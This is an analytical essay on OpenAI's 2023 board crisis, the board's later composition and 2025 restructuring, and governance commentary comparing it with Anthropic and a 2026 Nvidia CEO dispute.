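The board told Murati about the firing on Thursday night and told Microsoft about a minute before the announcement. MacLellan (2023), in *OpenAI made 5 huge governance missteps*, collected governance experts' objections that the board's chair hadn't known beforehand and that the news came out on a Friday. *Chief Executive* called the firing "a case study in how not to treat a CEO with a powerful followership".

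Brockman, the chair, said that he and Altman were "shocked and saddened", as O'Brien (2023) reported in *OpenAI's ex-chairman accuses board of going rogue in firing Altman*. Not telling him beforehand is the easiest of these choices to defend. He was Altman's close ally and was about to lose his own seat, so telling him would have been much the same as telling Altman.

Whether the board should have told Microsoft in advance is a harder question. The board had no obligation to consult an investor, and Nadella might have warned Altman. But Microsoft could afford to hire OpenAI's entire staff, so its reaction was one of the most important things for the directors to predict. They could have called Nadella a few hours before the announcement, once all four had signed. By then Altman could no longer have changed the vote, and the call would have given the directors some warning of what Microsoft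 might do.

Sonnenfeld's criteria are little help here, because they don't cover an outside company that has no vote but can offer everyone a job.

### Three chief executives in a weekend

HR Dive pointed out that OpenAI had three chief executives between Friday and Monday. In Business Standard's view, the board had given little thought to a successor. Sundberg (2024), in *Altman, Musk, and the dangers of superstar CEOs*, advised unhappy boards not to fire a chief executive unless they are sure the dismissal will last.

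The board had a successor ready in Murati, who was a good choice on paper. She knew the company, had her own concerns about Altman and had supplied much of the evidence against him. But the directors did not have her commitment to defend the decision. She began trying to bring Altman back almost at once, so they replaced her with Shear, and according to the Chinese magazine she was the first to sign the employees' letter. 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI前CTO回忆奥特曼被罢免* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Bloomberg story, reports that Toner said in a deposition that Murati had been waiting to see which way the wind blew without realising that she decided its direction.

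Murati explained her change of sides at a Bloomberg conference in June 2026. She said that OpenAI would probably have fallen apart if Altman had not returned, and that she felt she had to act quickly once she saw this. Her testimony in the Musk case two months earlier was similar. She has an obvious interest in this version, since it presents her as rescuing the company. Still, with nearly all the employees threatening to leave, it is hard to believe that OpenAI would have carried on as before. Toner's remark suggests that Murati was partly responsible for the danger. If she had told staff on the first day that she shared the board's concerns, fewer of them might have signed.

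The revolt shows how poorly the directors had prepared. Sutskever badly misjudged employees he worked with every day. He testified that he hadn't expected them to cheer, but hadn't expected them to feel strongly either way. WilmerHale likewise found that the board did not anticipate that the firing would destabilise the company.

The employees' letter is much weaker evidence about whether Altman had been honest with the board. LegalTech News (2024) pointed out that the firing derailed a share sale that would have paid employees. They could also threaten to leave at little risk, since Microsoft was offering them jobs. Toner said on the podcast that staff heard they had only two choices, Altman's immediate return or the destruction of the company. Few of those who signed can have known what was in Sutskever's memo.

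### Defenders of the board

Some people defended the directors from the first weekend. *OpenAI investors' race to reinstate Sam Altman* (Mollman, 2023) reports that Gary Marcus, who later wrote about AI bills with Sonnenfeld, felt "sick to his stomach" as investors tried to overpower the board. Newcomer's *Give OpenAI's Board Some Time* asked for patience, noting that Altman had been through contentious breakups before. It also quoted the investor Ron Conway, who compared the firing to the "coup" that pushed Jobs out of Apple in 1985. Conway meant this as a criticism, but Sonnenfeld says he supported Jobs's firing.

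It was a lot to ask people to be patient when the board wouldn't give its reasons, but those reasons look considerably better now. A board whose main job is oversight can't do that job if it doesn't believe the chief executive, and loss of trust can justify a dismissal even if no single incident would. Toner and McCauley made roughly this argument in 2024, writing that "we stand by the board's action". They are not neutral, and Altman disputes the charge, but the documents and other insiders' testimony now support their case too. Sonnenfeld's support for Altman's return is therefore easier to defend as a judgement on how the board behaved than on Altman's candour.

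Skeet (2023), an ethicist at the Markkula Center for Applied Ethics, went further, arguing that OpenAI's board existed to take profit out of the decision and that the employees who revolted may have cared more about profit than the directors did. She accepted that the directors sincerely believed that allowing the company to be destroyed could be consistent with its mission. If they were right, they had no duty to preserve OpenAI, so Murati's warning that it would have fallen apart doesn't settle the matter.

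Skeet is right about the duty, but her argument leaves out what the employees would have done next. Most of them had threatened to follow Altman to Microsoft, where they could have continued the same work without a nonprofit board overseeing them. Even directors who cared only about the mission would have needed a plan to prevent that.

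## Altman's return, the new board and nonprofit control of AI companies

OpenAI's directors had no such plan, and by 21 November they had little left to bargain with except their own seats. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board, but the directors got something in exchange. D'Angelo, who had also voted to fire Altman, stayed. Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of the software company Salesforce, became chair, and Summers took the third seat. Altman and Brockman got their jobs back but not their board seats, and the new directors commissioned the WilmerHale review.

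Microsoft gained less from Altman's return than it might have expected. Goswami and Capoot, in *Sam Altman’s back. Here’s who’s on the new OpenAI board*, reported talks about giving it a board seat. When OpenAI made the return official on 29 November, Microsoft received only an observer's seat, which let it attend meetings but not vote (Fortune, 2023). It gave up that seat in July 2024. But Altman's post about coming back, quoted by Gordon (2023), mentioned Nadella's support alongside the new board, a fair indication that they had made his return possible.

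Sonnenfeld said three years later that he had supported Altman's return. He does not appear to have published a view of the directors who took over, or of whether a nonprofit should control a company like OpenAI. His reasons for supporting Altman are thin. In November 2026, Sonnenfeld, Henriques and Tian wrote that some founders "have earned a second act", and discussed Altman right after Steve Jobs. They argued that Apple took Jobs back only after he had learned how to lead, and Sonnenfeld, who knew Jobs, thought exile had reshaped him. Jobs was away for about twelve years and Altman for five days, so the same reasoning can't justify Altman's return. The article also points to the employee uprising, which explains why the board gave in but doesn't show that it was right to do so.

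### The board since 2023

MacLellan (2023), in *3 problems with the new OpenAI board*, reported complaints that the three-man board was too small, lacked diversity and needed a succession plan. The succession plan was the most pressing need, since OpenAI had just gone through a leadership crisis without one. Goswami and Capoot noted a shift from researchers towards people with business backgrounds. Toner and Sutskever had known the most about AI of the outgoing directors, and nobody on the new board had comparable knowledge.

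Sonnenfeld's June 2023 op-ed had cited Summers on the disruption of professional work, and Fortune's *Larry Summers … just joined OpenAI’s board* (2023) reported his view that ChatGPT was "coming for the cognitive class". These opinions are relevant to a nonprofit that is supposed to make AI benefit everyone, but they don't help a director decide whether a particular model is safe to release.

Altman rejoined the board in March 2024. ChatGPT Is Eating the World (2024) lists the three new directors who joined with him. Sue Desmond-Hellmann is a physician who had run the Gates Foundation, and Nicole Seligman is a lawyer who had been Sony's general counsel. Fidji Simo, then chief executive of the grocery delivery company Instacart, had earlier run the Facebook app, according to Gerut (2024).

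Axios objected that Altman's return to the board locked "Silicon Valley's billionaire class" into control of AI, at the expense of scientists, engineers and governments. That description fits the technology executives better than it fits Desmond-Hellmann or Seligman. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz worried that, as far as he could tell, none of the three newcomers understood AI technically or had ever expressed a view on its safety. But he also noted that they had no known strong bonds to Altman, so Altman did not obviously control the board.

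The arithmetic supports Mowshowitz's second point. Four directors fired Altman in 2023, and his opponents needed all four votes. By March 2024 the board had seven directors, so a majority was still four, but Altman was the only manager among them and any four of the six outsiders could have fired him.

| Date | Change to the board |
|---|---|
| November 2023 | Toner, McCauley and Sutskever leave, as do Altman and Brockman; Taylor and Summers join D'Angelo |
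| March 2024 | Altman returns; Desmond-Hellmann, Seligman and Simo join |
| June 2024 | Paul Nakasone, a former head of the National Security Agency, joins |
| August 2024 | Zico Kolter, a machine-learning professor at Carnegie Mellon, joins |
| January 2025 | Adebayo Ogunlesi, an infrastructure investor, joins |
| 2025 | Simo leaves the board to take a senior job at OpenAI |
| November 2025 | Summers resigns after the release of his correspondence with Jeffrey Epstein |
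| September 2026 | Paul Christiano joins |

Kolter and Christiano are the best answers to the complaint about expertise. Christiano led research at OpenAI on alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend, and left in 2021. Sonnenfeld would probably warn against expecting much from expertise, since Enron had an accounting professor on its board. But a director who can see what is missing from a safety evaluation needs to rely less on the chief executive's word.

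### The argument over hybrid structures

Many governance specialists concluded from the firing that OpenAI's structure had made trouble likely. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Corporate Governance Lessons from the OpenAI Controversy* (2024) traced much of the conflict to the competing goals of altruism, safety, research and profit. Glass Lewis, which advises shareholders on how to vote, cautioned in *OpenAI and the Value of Governance* (2023) that OpenAI was too unusual to offer ordinary companies many lessons. It still thought the affair showed how a board without a broad range of relevant experience can affect a company's finances and its relations with employees and investors. INSEAD Knowledge, a business school's magazine, argued that OpenAI's governance had not kept up with the company's growth and that a corporate mission "is not set in stone".

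These criticisms rest on the argument that OpenAI needed Microsoft's money and computers as well as its own staff, and that Microsoft and the staff could both leave. Directors who answer to neither have no routine way of finding out what either will tolerate, so they may find out only when the company is falling apart. The events of November 2023 fit this fairly well. However, the argument shows only that directors need to know what investors and employees think. They could learn that from an observer or a staff council without giving either group a vote.

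INSEAD's advice about the mission also suits a business better than a charity. A company can drop a product line when the market changes, but the law ties a nonprofit's assets to its charitable purpose, and its directors can't abandon that purpose just because it has become inconvenient.

Sonnenfeld has come closest to addressing this debate in his criticism of Huang's supporters. He, Tian and Henriques wrote that any executive entrusted with other people's money owes a duty "to their shareholders first", above personal enrichment. If he meant this to cover every company, the principle counts against OpenAI's arrangement, in which the mission came first. But he was probably thinking of ordinary companies like Nvidia, and OpenAI's investors had agreed in writing that the charter took precedence over their interests.

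Defenders of the structure, such as Skeet, reply that it was meant to make directors independent of investors, because directors can hardly restrain a profitable business on the public's behalf if the people profiting from it can replace them. On this view, the design failed because it was too weak. The directors had the legal power to dismiss Altman, but investors and employees pressured them into reinstating him within days.

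Boards can be pressed into taking back a chief executive even without the hybrid structure that both sides blame. Nvidia is an ordinary listed company whose directors answer to shareholders, yet they took Huang back twelve days after he resigned. Forlini and Kahn (2026) report in *Incompetent or pragmatic?* that the share price had plunged, shareholders wanted Huang back, and President Trump phoned into a board meeting to argue for him. Linda Ford, who heads the Chartered Governance Institute UK & Ireland, told them that boards struggle to stand firm once a company depends so heavily on a single leader. OpenAI depended on Altman in the same way, and changing who appoints the directors would not change that.

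A company's structure affects whether giving way is a failure. Jesse Fried of Harvard Law School told Forlini and Kahn that Nvidia's directors had been true to their duty to create long-term value for shareholders, because the stock market responded very positively. One day's trading is weak evidence about the long term, but Fried's argument at least makes sense for Nvidia. Investors were also delighted by Altman's return, but OpenAI's directors couldn't have used the same argument because their duty was to humanity.

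### What the 2025 restructuring changed

OpenAI's restructuring in October 2025 mostly preserved what the defenders of independence wanted, at least on paper. The nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, appoints every director of the commercial company, OpenAI Group, and can remove them at any time. Investors hold conventional stock with no cap on their returns, but they still don't choose the board.

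The foundation received about 26 percent of the company, a stake worth roughly $130 billion at the time. It also got a warrant that entitles it to more shares if their price has risen more than tenfold after fifteen years. Microsoft held about 27 percent, and current and former employees and other investors held the remaining 47 percent.

This stake gives the foundation's directors a large and visible reason not to destroy the company through a sudden decision, which critics of the old board should welcome. But the foundation's charitable spending depends on the same share price, so holding back a profitable model would cost its own programmes money. That would make the decision harder for its directors than for a board with no stake in the company.

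The foundation also has a Safety and Security Committee, which Kolter chairs. OpenAI's directors set it up in May 2024 with Altman as a member, and he left it that September. Under terms the attorneys general of Delaware and California negotiated, the committee can demand safeguards and halt a model's release, even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it. The terms also require the company's directors to consider only the mission when they decide questions of safety and security, whereas directors of a public benefit corporation would otherwise weigh shareholders' profits too.

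The committee's power to delay a release is the restructuring's best feature. In 2023, the directors' main power was to dismiss the chief executive, which is hard to explain without evidence and very hard to reverse. A committee that delays a release can give a technical reason and allow the release once the problem is fixed, so employees would have far less cause to revolt. But the committee depends on managers for most of what it knows, so it could run into the same lack of candour that the old board complained about. Blocking a release also does nothing about dangers that arise while a company trains a model or uses it internally.

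The foundation's power to remove the company's directors looks weaker in practice than on paper, because the two boards were nearly identical when the restructuring took effect. Kolter sat only on the foundation's board and attended the company's meetings as an observer, while the others, including Altman, sat on both. If the company's directors neglected the mission, largely the same people would decide whether to remove them. The foundation's board would be a much better check if most of its members did not sit on the company's board.

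The restructuring also doesn't stop employees from leaving together, as they threatened to do in 2023. They own shares in the company, so they would again lose money if the directors lowered its value. Microsoft's large stake gives it a reason to want OpenAI to survive, but it had a reason in 2023 too and still offered every OpenAI employee a job.

Anthropic has divided control differently. According to *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), an independent trust can appoint a majority of Anthropic's directors, while the founders keep 50.1 percent of the votes on general shareholder matters. Outside investors therefore can't outvote the founders on those matters, which protects the mission as long as the founders care about it. The hardest case for the trust would be a dispute with the founders, because they include the chief executive and many employees would presumably follow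 them.

### Sonnenfeld on Nvidia's board

Sonnenfeld's fullest criticism of an AI company's directors concerns Nvidia, and parts of it strengthen the case for the OpenAI directors whose defeat he supported. On the day Huang resigned, Sonnenfeld and Tian (2026), in *Nvidia board’s idolatry of Jensen Huang*, accused the board of missing obvious warnings about a customer that had bought billions of dollars of chips amid suspicions of smuggling to China. They relied on the Caremark doctrine, which a Delaware court established in 1996. Under it, directors breach their duty of loyalty if they don't honestly try to monitor the company's main risks, or if they knowingly disregard warning signs.

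Sonnenfeld and Tian gave the examples of Blue Bell Creameries and Boeing. Blue Bell, an ice cream maker, had no system for board oversight of food safety before a deadly listeria outbreak. Boeing had no board committee responsible for aircraft safety before the 737 MAX crashes, and a lawsuit against its directors settled for $237.5 million. They concluded that on risks that could ruin the company, "the board cannot simply trust management".

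Sonnenfeld did not apply this rule to OpenAI, but it fits. Safety was the central risk there, and Toner said that Altman had given the board inaccurate information about it. Directors who heard this from senior managers and did nothing would have been ignoring a red flag. The rule suggests that they were right to act, but not that they should have fired Altman, and certainly not without an inquiry.

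The two examples also fit poorly with Sonnenfeld's long-held view that good boards depend on character and process more than structure, since Blue Bell and Boeing lacked structure. Six days later, he, Tian and Henriques dismissed structural remedies for Nvidia as "irrelevant cliches". Some of their criticisms were fair. Charles Elson of the University of Delaware had blamed dual-class shares, which give some owners extra votes, but Nvidia doesn't have them. Richard LeBlanc of York University had called for an independent chair, and they replied that Nvidia already had an independent lead director. But a bad structural proposal doesn't show that structure is unimportant, and OpenAI has since created the kind of safety committee that Boeing lacked.

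In the *Time* article *Why Jensen Huang Should Not Be Reinstated as Nvidia's CEO*, Sonnenfeld, Henriques and Tian (2026) also argued against taking Huang back, calling his exit "the defining test of a great company". In *Fortune* the same day, they presented strong earnings under the interim chief executive, Colette Kress, as proof that Nvidia could flourish without him. Kress had been in charge for less than a week, so the earnings mostly came from Huang's time in charge. But she was willing to do the job, which gave Nvidia's directors an alternative to Huang, whereas OpenAI's directors had lost Murati as an alternative to Altman.

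The summary of their article on Huang's return describes Nvidia's board as the weakest Sonnenfeld has seen in five decades of studying boards. Taken literally, that ranks it below the OpenAI board of 2023, and there is a reasonable case for doing so. Nvidia's chairman said on 17 November that the board did not intend to reinstate Huang, and six days later the same directors said they were satisfied with his candour. Toner and McCauley never said that about Altman. They gave up their seats and continued to defend the decision to fire him.

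Sonnenfeld had something to lose by criticising Huang, who had attended his Yale forums and features in *When Machines Act*, Sonnenfeld's forthcoming book with Henriques and the investor David Siegel. His criticism makes it harder to attribute his support for Altman to a general loyalty to chief executives.
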